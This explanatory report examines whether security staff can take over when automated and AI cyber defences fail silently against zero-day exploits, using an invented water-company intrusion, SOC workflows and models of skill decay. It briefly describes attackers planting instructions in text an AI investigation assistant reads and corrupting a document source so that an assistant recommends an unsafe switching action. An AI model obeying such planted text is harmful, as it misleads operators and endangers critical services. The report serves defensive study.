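# Can people take over when AI cyber defences fail against unknown attacks?

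## What an automated cyber defence does and what taking over from it requires

Automated cyber defence is software that detects, sorts, investigates or blocks attacks on an organisation's computers with little human action. For a long time this meant antivirus programs and firewalls that worked from lists of known threats. It now also includes statistical models that detect unusual behaviour, and large language models, the technology behind chatbots, that gather evidence about a warning and write up a finding. Larger organisations usually pair the software with a security operations centre (SOC), the team that watches their systems for attacks and starts the response. These organisations often assume in their emergency plans that people will take over if an attack gets past the software.

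That assumption is most doubtful during a zero-day exploit, an attack through a software flaw that had no fix when the attack began. Most automated defences work best against attacks that resemble earlier ones, and a zero-day exploit may resemble none. The organisation then needs override capacity, which is the ability to stop, replace or work without its automation in time to limit the harm. No study has yet measured override capacity directly in cybersecurity. Any estimate of it has to start from what the software routinely does, because that is the work people would have to take over.

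### One attack from entry to recovery

In an invented example, a water company's office staff log in from home through a remote-access appliance, a box at the edge of the network that checks passwords and lets people in. The appliance leads to the office network, which in turn connects to the operational technology (OT), the computers that control physical processes, in this case the pumps and chlorine dosing.

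At two in the morning an attacker sends the appliance a malformed request. The company's firewall lets it through because it looks like the login traffic the appliance is meant to receive. The request triggers a flaw unknown to the manufacturer, and the appliance starts running the attacker's code. The only person involved in this step is whoever configured the appliance months earlier. Exploits of software flaws, both old and new, began 32% of the intrusions in Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), more than any other method.

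The attacker then collects passwords and prepares a way back in. VulnCheck, an American company that tracks which flaws attackers use, recorded this in November 2026 on decoy copies of OpenEMR, a medical-records system. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) describes intruders stealing database passwords, installing web shells (small programs that accept commands through a web page) and leaving a backdoor. They used newly published flaws rather than zero-days, but what intruders do after entry depends little on how they got in.

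Any alert comes at about this point. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) programs on laptops and servers record what starts on each machine and what it connects to, and network sensors add their own records. A central log system checks all these records against a long list of rules and raises an alert when one matches. People wrote or bought those rules and chose which machines send logs, and their choices leave gaps. Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* that missing records from domain controllers, the servers that check everyone's password, can hide an attacker's movement from one machine to the next.

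A person or a program then has to sort the alerts. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 119 works on this task and divides it into four stages. Software discards alerts that are probably false, ranks the rest, links those that seem to belong to one attack, and uses a language model to summarise the result. The first two stages do the work that "Tier 1" analysts do in a conventional security operations centre (SOC), where they make the first judgement on each alert. Tier 2 analysts investigate and escalate, and Tier 3 analysts hunt for intruders and do the forensic work.

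SOCs hand that job over because they receive too many alerts for people to check, and very few are real. In one large SOC that Ndichu and colleagues cite, only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack. If a share *p* of alerts is real, and a filter keeps a share *t* of the real ones and a share *f* of the false ones, then the real share of what it keeps is *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). With *p* = 0.0001, even a filter with *t* = 99% and *f* = 1% keeps 99 real alerts and 9,999 false ones out of a million, so less than 1% of the alerts that reach an analyst are real. For half of them to be real, the filter could let through only about one in ten thousand false alerts. A stricter filter shortens the queue but may discard the one alert caused by the water company's intruder. With too little filtering, analysts leave alerts unchecked. Mohsin and colleagues cite a global study in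 which SOC teams faced 4,484 alerts a day and ignored 67% of them.

Next, an analyst investigates where a login came from, what the account did afterwards, and whether other machines show the same traces. A language-model assistant can now run many of these searches and draft the conclusion. The assistant's authority varies. Mohsin and colleagues describe five levels of autonomy, from fully manual work to software that acts alone. As autonomy increases, the human role shrinks from doing the task to approving it to checking it afterwards.

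Containment is heavily automated for routine cases. Many SOCs run "playbooks", which are predefined sequences of conditions and actions. For example, if a certain alert appears on a certain kind of machine, the playbook cuts the machine off the network, blocks the outside address and revokes the user's access. Anything unusual goes to an incident responder, a specialist who investigates, contains and removes ongoing attacks. At the water company, people would normally make decisions about the pumps themselves, because cutting off the wrong controller can cause the disruption the attacker wants.

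Recovery means removing the intruder and restoring what the intruder damaged. Software copies back the data and reinstalls the machines, while people decide which backup predates the break-in and judge when the network is clean. Installing the manufacturer's fix closes the hole but does not remove an intruder who has already used it. For this reason, a June 2026 directive from CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, requires federal agencies in the worst cases to install a fix within three days and carry out a forensic check for an earlier compromise (summarised in Cornelißen 2026, *100.000 CVEs*).

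### Why a zero-day exploit can pass each kind of detection

The oldest method compares activity with signatures, which are stored patterns such as a sequence of bytes in a malicious file or an address that criminals have used. The method is fast, and an analyst can see at once why an alert fired. But it works only if somebody has already found the attack, studied it and distributed the pattern, which has not happened for a zero-day exploit. Signatures can still catch an attacker who enters through a zero-day exploit and later installs a known tool, though a careful attacker will avoid known tools.

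In anomaly detection, a model spends some weeks learning how much data each account normally moves, at what hours, and which machines usually communicate with each other. It then scores each new event by how improbable it is and raises an alert when the score passes a chosen threshold. No one needs to have seen the attack before, so this is the more promising of the two older methods against a zero-day. But the model measures how unusual an event is, which is a poor guide to whether it is malicious. The water company's intruder logs in with a real employee's password and uses the same administration tools as the IT department, so little of this activity is improbable. Lowering the threshold would catch more of it but would also flag every employee who works late, and the few real attacks would soon be hard to find among the false alerts. If the intruder was already present while the model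 was learning, the model also treats the intrusion as part of normal behaviour.

In an AI investigation, a language model starts from an alert and tries to establish what happened. It can query logs, look up an address and combine clues for which nobody wrote a rule. For example, it might conclude that a remote-access appliance has no good reason to open files on the billing server. This is closer to what a human investigator does, and it is the best argument for expecting automated defences to cope with new attacks. The model is limited mostly by the information it receives. An assistant that waits for an alert does nothing if none comes, and it can only analyse records that exist. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, note that most devices at the network's edge, including routers and security appliances, carry no EDR software. They counted 14 zero-days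 in such devices in 2025 and think the true number was higher, because so few tools can observe an attack there.

An attacker can also try to mislead the assistant, for example by planting instructions in text that it will read. It is uncertain how often AI investigation would catch a real zero-day intrusion. Ndichu and colleagues analysed 87 core studies and found that only a small subset had evidence from working SOCs. Resistance to deliberate deception was among the persistent gaps. Their literature search ended in April 2026, so it leaves out newer products, which may well do better.

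Attackers sometimes break in through the defence itself. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, found that in the first half of 2026 attackers exploited flaws in security tools faster than flaws in most other kinds of product. Security tools have wide access to an organisation's machines, and an intruder who controls one can change what it reports.

### Declared and silent failure

A defence can fail in a way that everyone notices. The console goes blank, the supplier announces an outage, or hundreds of machines stop sending records at once. In a declared failure like this, staff know they have lost the tool and roughly when, so they can call in colleagues and start checking by hand.

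In a silent failure, the tool reports that all is well while the attack proceeds, as on the water company's first night. The staff don't know they need to take over until they learn of the problem some other way, for example when a customer complains about the water, the police telephone, or an operator sees a pump start that nobody started. This can take a long time. *M-Trends 2026* reports that the median intruder went undetected for 14 days, and that the median was 122 days in cases of espionage and of North Korean IT workers hired under false identities. These figures cover all kinds of defences, including poor ones, so they do not measure how AI tools fail. They also leave out intrusions that nobody has found yet.

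The boundary between the two kinds of failure depends partly on how the people watching interpret what they see. If an attacker switches off the EDR program on a single laptop, the console shows one machine fewer. Strictly, that is a declared failure, but on most days an analyst would assume that someone had closed the laptop.

### Five acts that go by the name of override

Human override covers at least five acts, and in most organisations different people perform them. Plans and product brochures tend to describe it as a single act.

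| Act | Who does it | What they need to know | What they need access to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping or reversing an automated action | SOC analyst or security engineer, sometimes the supplier | Which rule or model acted, what it changed, what depends on the change | Administrator rights on the defence tool, by a route that the tool itself cannot lock |
| Finding and diagnosing the attack unaided | Senior analysts and incident responders | How attackers move, what is normal on this network, how to read raw records | Logs and disk copies that the attacker has not altered |
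| Isolating systems | Network engineers and OT engineers, on a manager's authority | Which connections exist and which of them the service needs | Firewalls, switches and, in the last resort, the cables |
| Running the service by hand | Plant operators, nurses, dispatchers | The physical or clinical process, and procedures that work without computers | Local controls, paper forms, and enough people for every shift |
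| Rebuilding | IT and OT engineers, with suppliers | When the intrusion began, and in what order systems depend on each other | Clean backups, installation files, spare equipment |

Stopping an automated action is the smallest of these and the one designers most often provide for. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a paper on AI in critical infrastructure, recommend what they call bounded deployment, in which the AI has narrow permissions, a person approves consequential steps, and there is a prepared way to undo them. This helps when the defence does something wrong, such as locking out the night shift. It does not help in a silent failure, where the defence has taken no action that could be undone.

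Diagnosis is much more involved. The responder at the water company may start with one odd login, and must then list every machine the account touched, pull the records of what ran on each, put the events in order and work backwards to the first. The events lead back to the remote-access appliance, which has no EDR records, so the responder copies its storage and examines that. An assistant would normally have written most of the searches. *Unaided performance* is how well a person does a task without the usual automated help, as the responder must here.

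Isolation is the deliberate disconnection of vital systems from other networks, to stop an attack while service continues. It needs much less diagnosis. An engineer who knows only that something is wrong in the office network can still cut the link between the offices and the pumps, which gives people time to investigate. But the engineer has to know where the links are. Mohsin and colleagues report that equipment inventories are often incomplete, especially where office systems and OT meet, and a forgotten maintenance connection can leave the attacker a way in. Someone, possibly on a night shift, must also have the authority to disconnect on incomplete evidence and accept the consequences.

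Once the pumps are off the network, running them is a job for plant operators rather than the SOC. The operators know how to run a pumping station from its local panel, but they may never have met the security team. *Manual control*, meaning people doing work that automation normally does, therefore requires two separate sets of skills, one for investigating attacks and one for running the plant. A company can have plenty of one and almost none of the other. When a utility tells its regulator that it has a manual fallback, it may mean only that its staff can run the plant by hand.

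Rebuilding takes the longest and depends on the diagnosis. If the responder dates the attacker's entry a week too late, the engineers may restore a backup that already contains the backdoor.

### How the human side fails

Suppose the organisation has named the people and given them the access. They can still fail, and the cause determines the cure.

The youngest analyst at the water company has read thousands of AI summaries but has never built a timeline from raw logs. This is an unformed skill, one that a person never acquired because automation did the work through which people used to learn it. An older colleague built such timelines every week until the company bought the assistant, and is now slow and makes mistakes. This is skill decay, the loss of a skill through lack of practice. A refresher course may restore the older analyst's skill, but the younger one would have to learn it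 for the first time. Staff numbers don't show this difference because the rota lists both analysts as qualified.

The remaining two failures can affect someone whose skills are intact. A person is *out of the loop* if they have not followed the current situation closely enough to take over at once. An excellent responder called at four in the morning and an analyst who has sat in front of the screen all night while the software closed the alerts are both out of the loop. They need time to find out what has happened before they can use their skills.

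*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output, or to miss problems it does not flag. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in an electricity control room. An attacker corrupts a document source that an AI assistant consults, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. The operator follows the advice because they are tired and short of time and it fits the usual procedure. Automation bias is most dangerous in silent failures like this one, because the person who should discover the tool's error is relying on the tool to detect it.

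An exam taken during a quiet period with the assistant switched off would show unformed skill and skill decay. It would show little about the other two, because the candidate knows the tool is off and has nothing to catch up on.

### The scale of the problem in 2026

Software makers and researchers register newly found flaws under public CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) numbers. By mid-November 2026, VulnCheck had counted more than 100,000 new ones since January, over twice the total for all of 2025 (Loupia, 2026, *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu'en 2025*). VulnCheck attributes most of them to researchers working with AI. Another tracker, CVE.ICU, which Cornelißen cites, also shows a doubling, with 97,664 for the year by 14 November against 48,150 in 2025.

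Attackers use few of these flaws, about 1.4% according to VulnCheck. Cornelißen gives this as 1,363 flaws so far in 2026. Garrity explains that the percentage for the first half of the year is the number of flaws newly found to be under attack divided by the number newly published in the same months. Many of the flaws under attack are older, so the percentage is not the chance that a flaw published today will be exploited. It has fallen from 2.7% in late 2023, largely because the number of published flaws has grown so fast. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025. Garrity counted 495 exploited flaws in total for those six months. If Cornelißen's 1,363 was counted the same way, exploitation rose sharply after June, but the two counts may use different methods.

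True zero-days are rarer still. In the latest full-year count, Charrier and colleagues at Google recorded 90 flaws that attackers exploited in 2025 before a fix was publicly available, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. Of the 90, 43 were in business software and equipment, and about half of those were in security and networking products.

Figures for 2026 are only partial. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published at the end of September, counted 141 flaws that were both disclosed and exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, as reported by Greig (2026) in *Google*. The researchers attributed the rise to attackers turning published flaws into working attacks more quickly, "rather than a flood of new zero-days". VulnCheck's data fit this explanation. In the first half of 2026, 23.43%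 of its exploited flaws, or about 116, showed signs of attack on or before the day of CVE publication, down from 28.93% in 2025. The publication date only roughly indicates when a flaw became known, as Garrity acknowledged in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026).

All the zero-day counts are minimums. They include only attacks that somebody detected and made public, so they omit silent failures that nobody has discovered yet. They also understate how often a SOC faces an attack it has no pattern for. When attackers exploit a flaw within days of its publication, a company that has not yet installed the fix, and whose supplier has not yet written a signature, is in practically the same position as the victim of a zero-day.

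## Why a better tool can leave a weaker human fallback

When an attack gets past a company's automated defence, the company depends on what its staff can do unaided. Staff learn and keep those skills largely by doing the work, and a better defence leaves them less of it to do.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described this problem in process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge, a psychologist, used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to what one would expect. Designers automate a plant partly because they consider the operator unreliable, but they can only automate the tasks they know how to automate. The operator is left with the rest, which is mostly watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong.

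Taking over requires the skill to steady the process by hand and the knowledge to work out what is wrong. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots in both directions. Bainbridge argued that an operator who has only monitored for a long time may have become a novice again, yet has to take over when something is already wrong with the plant and the job demands more skill than usual. Diagnosis also gets harder, because people can quickly recall only what they use often. She also thought that people learn how a plant works by acting on it and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching alone would not replace the lost practice.

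Besides skill decay, Bainbridge raised the problem of operators who never learn the skills at all. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her time, and she reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. If so, the first years after automation are a poor guide to later ones, because a plant may cope well with every breakdown while the veterans are there, even though nobody is learning to replace them.

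She also thought that monitoring was a difficult job for people. Even a motivated person cannot watch an uneventful display attentively for more than about half an hour, so an alarm has to monitor it, and then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Automatic control can also "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it until the process is beyond control. She therefore wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously", which for a cyber defence would mean declaring every failure.

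She recommended a short period of hands-on control in each shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. But she noted that simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults, a limit that applies directly to zero-day exploits. For these, trainers can teach only general problem-solving strategies. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automation, which rarely needs anyone to step in, may require the most spending on training. *The ironies of 'human factors'* (Hollnagel and Dekker, 2024) later applied the idea to remedies such as training and written procedures, which can also make a problem worse.

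*The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies both of Bainbridge's points to cybersecurity. A deskilled operator may be unable to step in when the AI misreads the context or an attacker manipulates it, and automating entry-level tasks may remove the work through which newcomers learned. The argument draws on other fields, such as medicine, and includes no measurements of security analysts. Bainbridge's paper gives good reasons to expect a weaker fallback, but it does not estimate how much weaker or address whether a well-informed organisation would still let this happen.

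### A model of detection with and without the tool

Gan and Gan (2026) use a mathematical model to quantify the problem in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. Li Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, and Eric Gan works at Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They model a company whose staff review software changes with the help of an automated checker, which then becomes unavailable. A SOC analyst who sorts alerts does similar work, but looks for attacks instead of errors.

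The share of errors that people catch is a poor measure of their skill, because someone who flags every case catches everything. Signal detection theory, a long-established branch of statistics, corrects for this with the sensitivity index *d'* (pronounced "d-prime"):

*d'* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of real errors that a person flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases they flag. The function *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For example, *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(5%) is −1.645. Someone who guesses flags both kinds of case equally often, so their *d'* is zero. Someone who catches half the errors while flagging 5% of the harmless cases has a *d'* of *z*(50%) − *z*(5%) = 0 − (−1.645) = 1.645.

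In the model, evidence about each case comes from three independent sources. Each source has a certain precision, meaning the inverse of the variance of its random noise. The precisions of independent sources add up, and *d'* is proportional to the square root of the total precision. The squares of *d'* therefore add up as well:

*d'*² = baseline evidence + human capability + the tool's evidence

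Baseline evidence is what people can see without special training, and Gan and Gan set it at 0.25. Human capability is what trained expertise adds to that. In their illustration, the tool's term drops to zero when the tool fails, leaving people with only baseline evidence and human capability.

In the model, human capability shrinks by 15% per period unless the organisation replenishes it by paying for training or by having staff do some routine work by hand, which is slower than using the machine. The organisation chooses the amounts of training and manual work that minimise their cost plus the expected harm from missed errors. Its managers foresee the loss of skill and the organisation bears all of the harm, so neither carelessness nor the chance to shift harm onto others can explain a decline in skill.

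### Three organisations with three tools

Gan and Gan compare three organisations that all accept a false-alarm rate of 5% and differ only in their tools, which have a *d'*² of 2.25, 6.25 and 16. The table shows each organisation after a long period in which its tool has worked, and then what happens when the tool fails.

| Tool | Routine work kept for practice | Human capability | Detection, tool working | Detection when the tool first fails | After 1 period | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
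|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Best | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

All the figures come from a simulation, and Gan and Gan chose its parameters for illustration rather than estimating them from a real team. They cite declines in unaided performance in colonoscopy and aviation, but note that this evidence does not isolate the mechanism in their model.

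The bottom row is easy to check by hand. While the tool works, *d'*² is 0.25 + 0.48 + 16 = 16.73, so *d'* is 4.090. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, *z*(hit rate) is 4.090 − 1.645 = 2.445, which on the bell curve is a hit rate of 99.3%. When the tool fails, *d'*² falls to 0.25 + 0.48 = 0.73 and *d'* to 0.854. *z*(hit rate) is then 0.854 − 1.645 = −0.791, a hit rate of 21.5%. People with no special training would catch 12.6%, so the organisation's experts are only about nine percentage points better than novices.

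The same formula shows why the organisation lets this happen. If it kept human capability at 2.46, like the intermediate organisation, detection with the best tool working would rise from 99.3% to 99.6%, an improvement few managers would pay for. With the tool down, the same people would catch 50% of errors instead of 21.5%. But the organisation would have to maintain their skill all the time, and the tool in the simulation is down only a fifth of the time.

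Buying the best tool is still sensible in the model. Over a long period in which the tool sometimes works and sometimes fails, the organisation with the best tool misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weakest tool. During failures, however, the best-equipped organisation misses 41.3% and the worst-equipped 23.0%. An organisation that wants low average harm would therefore keep a different amount of skill from one that must guarantee a minimum level of performance during every failure.

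Gan and Gan also calculate what such a guarantee would cost. If every organisation must be able to catch at least half of all errors whenever its tool fails, the two with weaker tools pay nothing extra, because their staff already meet the standard. The organisation with the best tool pays about 15% more. If all three start with the same level of skill, its cost per period rises from 0.701 to 0.807, still well below the intermediate organisation's 1.203. On these numbers, buying the best tool and paying for the reserve separately would be cheaper than avoiding good tools to protect skill, but an organisation that only minimises its expected costs has no reason to pay for the reserve.

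Much of the gap closes later because the organisations start rebuilding skill as soon as the tool fails. After ten periods, only about six percentage points separate the best-equipped from the worst-equipped. The model's periods have no defined length, so an intruder could have ten days to exploit the best-equipped organisation's weaker fallback if a period is a day, or ten months if it is a month.

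### Retraining, uptime and false alarms

A company that plans to retrain its people if the tool fails needs spare skill to begin with, because skill keeps declining until the new training takes effect. Gan and Gan show this with a separate calculation. Suppose the company needs a capability of 1, loses 10% of its capability per period, and has to wait four periods for new training to take effect. If it starts with exactly 1, it has 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729 for the next three decisions, all of them too little. To have 1 left at the fourth decision, it must start with 1/0.9³, or about 1.372, which is 37% more than it needs.

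In general, if a share *q* of skill survives each period and training takes *L* periods to help, the starting stock of skill must be the required amount divided by *q* to the power *L* − 1. With the same 10% loss and a lag of twelve periods, the company would need about 3.19 times the required skill. It would need less if trainees are already close to finishing, if working by hand during the failure restores some skill, or if qualified outsiders arrive sooner. Companies with an incident-response firm on contract are relying on outsiders. That may work for an ordinary break-in, but a zero-day that hits many of the firm's clients in the same week would leave some of them waiting.

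It may also be hard to go back to unaided work once everyone has stopped doing it. In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) modelled workers who copy their more successful colleagues and whose skill grows with practice and erodes with AI use. Someone who gives up the AI in a group that relies on it starts with almost no skill, does worse than everyone else, and may return to the AI before recovering. Whether the group returns to unaided work depends on how fast people relearn, not on how fast they lost the skill. A temporary advantage for the AI, such as a period of low prices, can leave the group dependent on it after the advantage has gone. Workers in the model decide for themselves whether to use the AI, whereas a company in an emergency can order its staff to work by hand, but it cannot order them to relearn faster.

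Average uptime is another poor guide to readiness. Two tools may each work 80% of the time, and a supplier could truthfully advertise the same availability for both, even if one fails at random in about one period in five and the other runs for about 33 periods and then stays down for about eight. Gan and Gan calculated the value of a first unit of human skill under each pattern, for the intermediate tool. With random failures, it is worth 2.46 whether or not the tool is working today. With long failures, it is worth 1.98 while the tool works and 4.38 while it is down. An organisation with the second tool therefore has less reason to build skill while the tool works, and much more reason once the tool has failed and the skill is already missing. However, long failures also make an organisation that bears only a small part of the harm more willing to invest at some point, because it knows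 that a failure today will probably continue tomorrow.

During a failure, the organisation can also detect more attacks by accepting more false alarms. If the staff of the best-equipped organisation flag 20% of harmless cases instead of 5%, the number to subtract from their *d'* of 0.854 falls from 1.645 to 0.842. The result is just above zero, and detection rises from 21.5% to 50.6% without any new skill. At the intermediate organisation, the same change raises detection from 50.0% to 78.9%.

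Whether a security team can tolerate this change depends on what it is sorting. Among a million harmless alerts, the change would add 150,000 false alarms, which no team could investigate. But if the team already knows that an intruder is inside and has to decide which servers to disconnect, it would cut off 40 healthy machines out of 200 instead of 10, which many companies would accept for a night.

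### Whether skill still counts while the tool works

Gan and Gan's main result depends on people contributing some evidence even when the tool is working. A better tool then makes their contribution less valuable, and the organisation keeps less of it. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) instead assumes that a working AI is better than the worker and that involving the worker lowers output. When the AI fails, output equals the worker's skill. A firm whose workers cannot leave therefore involves them only to have a better fallback later.

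The two models therefore differ on which improvements do damage. Singh and colleagues separate an AI's capability, meaning how good its output is when it works, from its reliability, meaning how often it works. In their model of a firm whose workers cannot leave, greater reliability reduces the firm's investment in skill, while greater capability has no effect on it. Gan and Gan's three tools all fail equally often, so the fall from 75.0% to 21.5% comes entirely from greater capability.

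Singh and colleagues also give a formula for the share of work a firm must route through a worker to keep the worker's skill constant. The share is *γ* / (*φπ* + *γ*), where *γ* is the rate of skill erosion, *φ* the rate of learning and *π* the probability that the AI fails. With their illustrative values of *γ* = 0.3 and *φ* = 0.5, the worker needs to do 57% of the work if the AI fails 45% of the time, and 92% if it fails 5% of the time. As failures become rarer, people need more practice to stay ready for them, but the firm has less reason to provide it.

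The result changes again if workers can move to another employer. Some will then prefer jobs that build their skill, and a firm may keep them involved in the work to attract them. In that case a more capable AI increases their involvement, and the more skilled workers get the practice instead of the least skilled. If workers care little about learning, however, mobility worsens the loss of practice, because the firm pays for skills that a competitor may get to use. Security analysts who change jobs easily might keep more practice than the simple version predicts, if they choose employers partly for what they will learn there.

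The assumption that fits a SOC depends on how much authority the AI has. An AI that closes alerts by itself and passes on only those it cannot handle is close to the system Singh and colleagues describe. An analyst who reads the AI's summary, checks some logs and then decides contributes evidence, as Gan and Gan assume. Many SOCs probably use both arrangements at different stages.

Even where people and the tool both contribute, a better tool does not always make skill less valuable. In Gan and Gan's model, a better tool makes skill less valuable at every level of tool quality if the false-alarm rate is above 2.28%. Alert sorting needs a far stricter limit, since so few alerts are real. Under a strict limit, weak evidence rarely reaches the threshold for an alarm, and skill and the tool can help each other to reach it. They are then complements, meaning that an improvement in one makes the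 other more valuable. This happens only where detection is below one half, so if the tool catches at least half the errors with no trained expert present, a better tool again reduces the investment in skill. A good product probably catches at least half of ordinary attacks without an expert, but it may not do so for zero-days. Most companies, however, will decide how much training to pay for based on ordinary attacks, because they see so many more of them.

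Some tools are also designed to be more useful to experts. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, distinguish productivity that AI gives any user from productivity that grows with the user's judgement. Automatic alert sorting mostly provides the first, while a search assistant that answers an incident responder's own questions provides more of the second. A company that uses the second kind of tool has more reason to keep its experts. It still has to give them practice, because in Caosun and Aral's model a worker's skill settles at their full potential multiplied by the share of time they work without AI. An analyst who uses either kind of AI half the time ends up at half their potential.

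The rule that evidence adds up also holds only if the human and the tool are independent. In *The Competence Shadow*, a theory about engineers who look for hazards in new machines, Siddique (2026) argues that human and tool are often not independent. An engineer who reads the AI's analysis first tends to think within its categories, spends most of the time checking what it contains, and doubts any hazard it omits. Managers who see how fast the AI works also allow engineers less time. If the engineer and the AI analyse the machine separately and combine their findings afterwards, only the time pressure remains. Siddique assumed the sizes of these effects and did not measure them. If the theory is broadly right, an analyst who starts from an AI summary adds less than the formula predicts, and the figures for detection with the tool working are too high.

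### Why organisations let skill run down

The organisations in the table bear all the harm they fail to prevent, but real ones seldom do. When a water company misses an attack, for example, its customers bear part of the harm. Gan and Gan repeat the calculation for an organisation that has the intermediate tool but bears only 30% of the harm. It keeps a capability of 0.57 instead of 2.46, and when the tool first fails it catches 23% of errors instead of 50%. Liability rules could correct this part of the problem, but they would not change the behaviour of an organisation that already counts every loss and still keeps little skill because failures are rare.

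Managers also tend to have shorter time horizons than the people they manage. Caosun and Aral show that even a fully informed decision-maker will adopt an AI that makes workers less productive in the long run if the early gains are large enough. This applies to more tools when the decision-maker is more impatient. The "augmentation trap" occurs when a manager judged on this quarter's output sets the level of AI use and the worker ends up worse off than without the AI.

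A firm may see the savings from AI in its accounts years before it sees the loss of human skill. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff. In the main simulation, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it begins to run short of senior staff. Its capacity for work that the AI does not cover falls by 41% to 79% at dates between 2035 and 2050. These dates depend on an assumed path of AI adoption, so they are of little use as forecasts. But an automated defence may not cover zero-day response, and a SOC could lose the ability to do that work while its monthly figures improve.

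Automation can also affect how new experts are trained. Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, formally models a concern similar to Bainbridge's about later generations. In the model, novices work alongside experts to learn skills that cannot be written down. Automating entry-level tasks raises output immediately, but the best experts then need fewer novices, so some novices learn from less skilled experts. The next generation can therefore be less skilled even if the number of entry-level jobs stays the same. But if automation lets the best experts run larger operations, more novices may learn from them.

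A firm that stops training juniors may plan to recruit experienced people later, but Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* (2026) points out that there will be nobody to recruit if every firm in the industry does the same. Insurance might reward firms that keep their staff in practice, but according to *Insuring the Fallback* (2026), a larger supply of AI liability insurance does not distinguish those firms from others unless insurers inspect how the staff actually work.

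Gan and Gan, Caosun and Aral, and Catrinescu all assume in their models that skill fades when people stop using it, so their results depend on that assumption. The models also suggest that the decline is avoidable. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), enough practice during AI-assisted work removes the tipping point beyond which a group becomes stuck with high AI use and low skill.

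### What an attacker changes

Gan and Gan assume that the organisation knows when its tool has failed, and they acknowledge that their framework does not establish protection against unknown kinds of failure. A zero-day exploit may make the tool fail silently, in which case rebuilding does not begin and the improvement shown in the table after one, five and ten periods does not happen. Even 21.5% may be too optimistic, because it applies to people who have stopped relying on the tool and are using their own judgement, and an analyst who still trusts an empty alert queue is not looking for the attack.

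However, a zero-day seldom disables a defence completely, since the tool may still catch what the intruder does next. If the failed tool kept a *d'*² of 2.25, the same as the weakest of the three tools when working, staff at the best-equipped organisation would catch about 53% of errors.

Human capability in the model is also specific to a type of error. Staff may be good at recognising stolen passwords but poor at recognising a new exploit. Gan and Gan warn that when a tool fails because the work has changed, people are left with unfamiliar cases. A *d'* measured on familiar attacks would then overstate what the staff can do.

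Their simulation also assumes that errors arrive at the same rate whether or not the tool works. That is reasonable for programming mistakes, but an attacker may cause the failure or wait for one. By the averages above, the best-equipped organisation misses about 0.7% of errors while its tool works and 41.3% during failures. The worst-equipped misses about 13% and 23.0%. If both keep the same staff, the one with the best tool does worse overall once more than about 40% of attacks fall within failures. An attacker who strikes just as a failure begins, after a long quiet spell, would get past the best-equipped organisation's staff 78.5% of the time.

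A guaranteed minimum protects better against such timing than a policy of minimising average harm, because it applies at every moment and the attacker gains nothing extra by choosing a particular one. But the attacker can try repeatedly. If the staff have a one-half chance of catching each attempt, and the attempts are independent, at least one of five will succeed 97% of the time. To catch 99% of attempts without the tool, at a 5% false-alarm rate, staff would need a capability of 15.5, about six times what the intermediate organisation has. This calculation omits the further chances staff get to notice an intruder, who usually has to take several steps after breaking in.

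The model also puts no limit on how many cases people can inspect, and it does not measure how quickly they decide. Gan and Gan acknowledge that it leaves out awareness of the current situation. A responder with an excellent *d'* could still act too late if they have not been following the situation or have thousands of alerts to read.

### When the human reserve can be small or zero

Gan and Gan point out that a second tool may supply the missing evidence, and they do not conclude that people should do as much of the work as possible. To catch half of all errors at a 5% false-alarm rate, an organisation needs a *d'*² of 1.645², or 2.71. The baseline supplies 0.25, which leaves 2.46. An independent second tool only slightly better than the weakest in the table would supply all of this, so the human capability required would be zero. To catch 90%, the people and the second tool together would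 have to supply 8.31.

This works only if the second tool is independent, which is hard to arrange in a SOC because two products from different suppliers may read the same logs. If the remote-access appliance at the water company keeps no record of what the attacker's code did, neither product will detect it.

An organisation may also be able to postpone the decision, bring in experts in time, or suspend the service until someone has checked it. Bainbridge likewise recommended automatic shutdown wherever it is simple and cheap, but recognised that an aircraft in flight must be stabilised instead. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

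The water company could take its customer website offline overnight without much harm, and would need very few skilled analysts to do it. But it could not stop the water for long, so it would need a tested way to isolate the pumps and enough operators who can run them from the local panels.

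## Measurements of skill after automation or lack of practice

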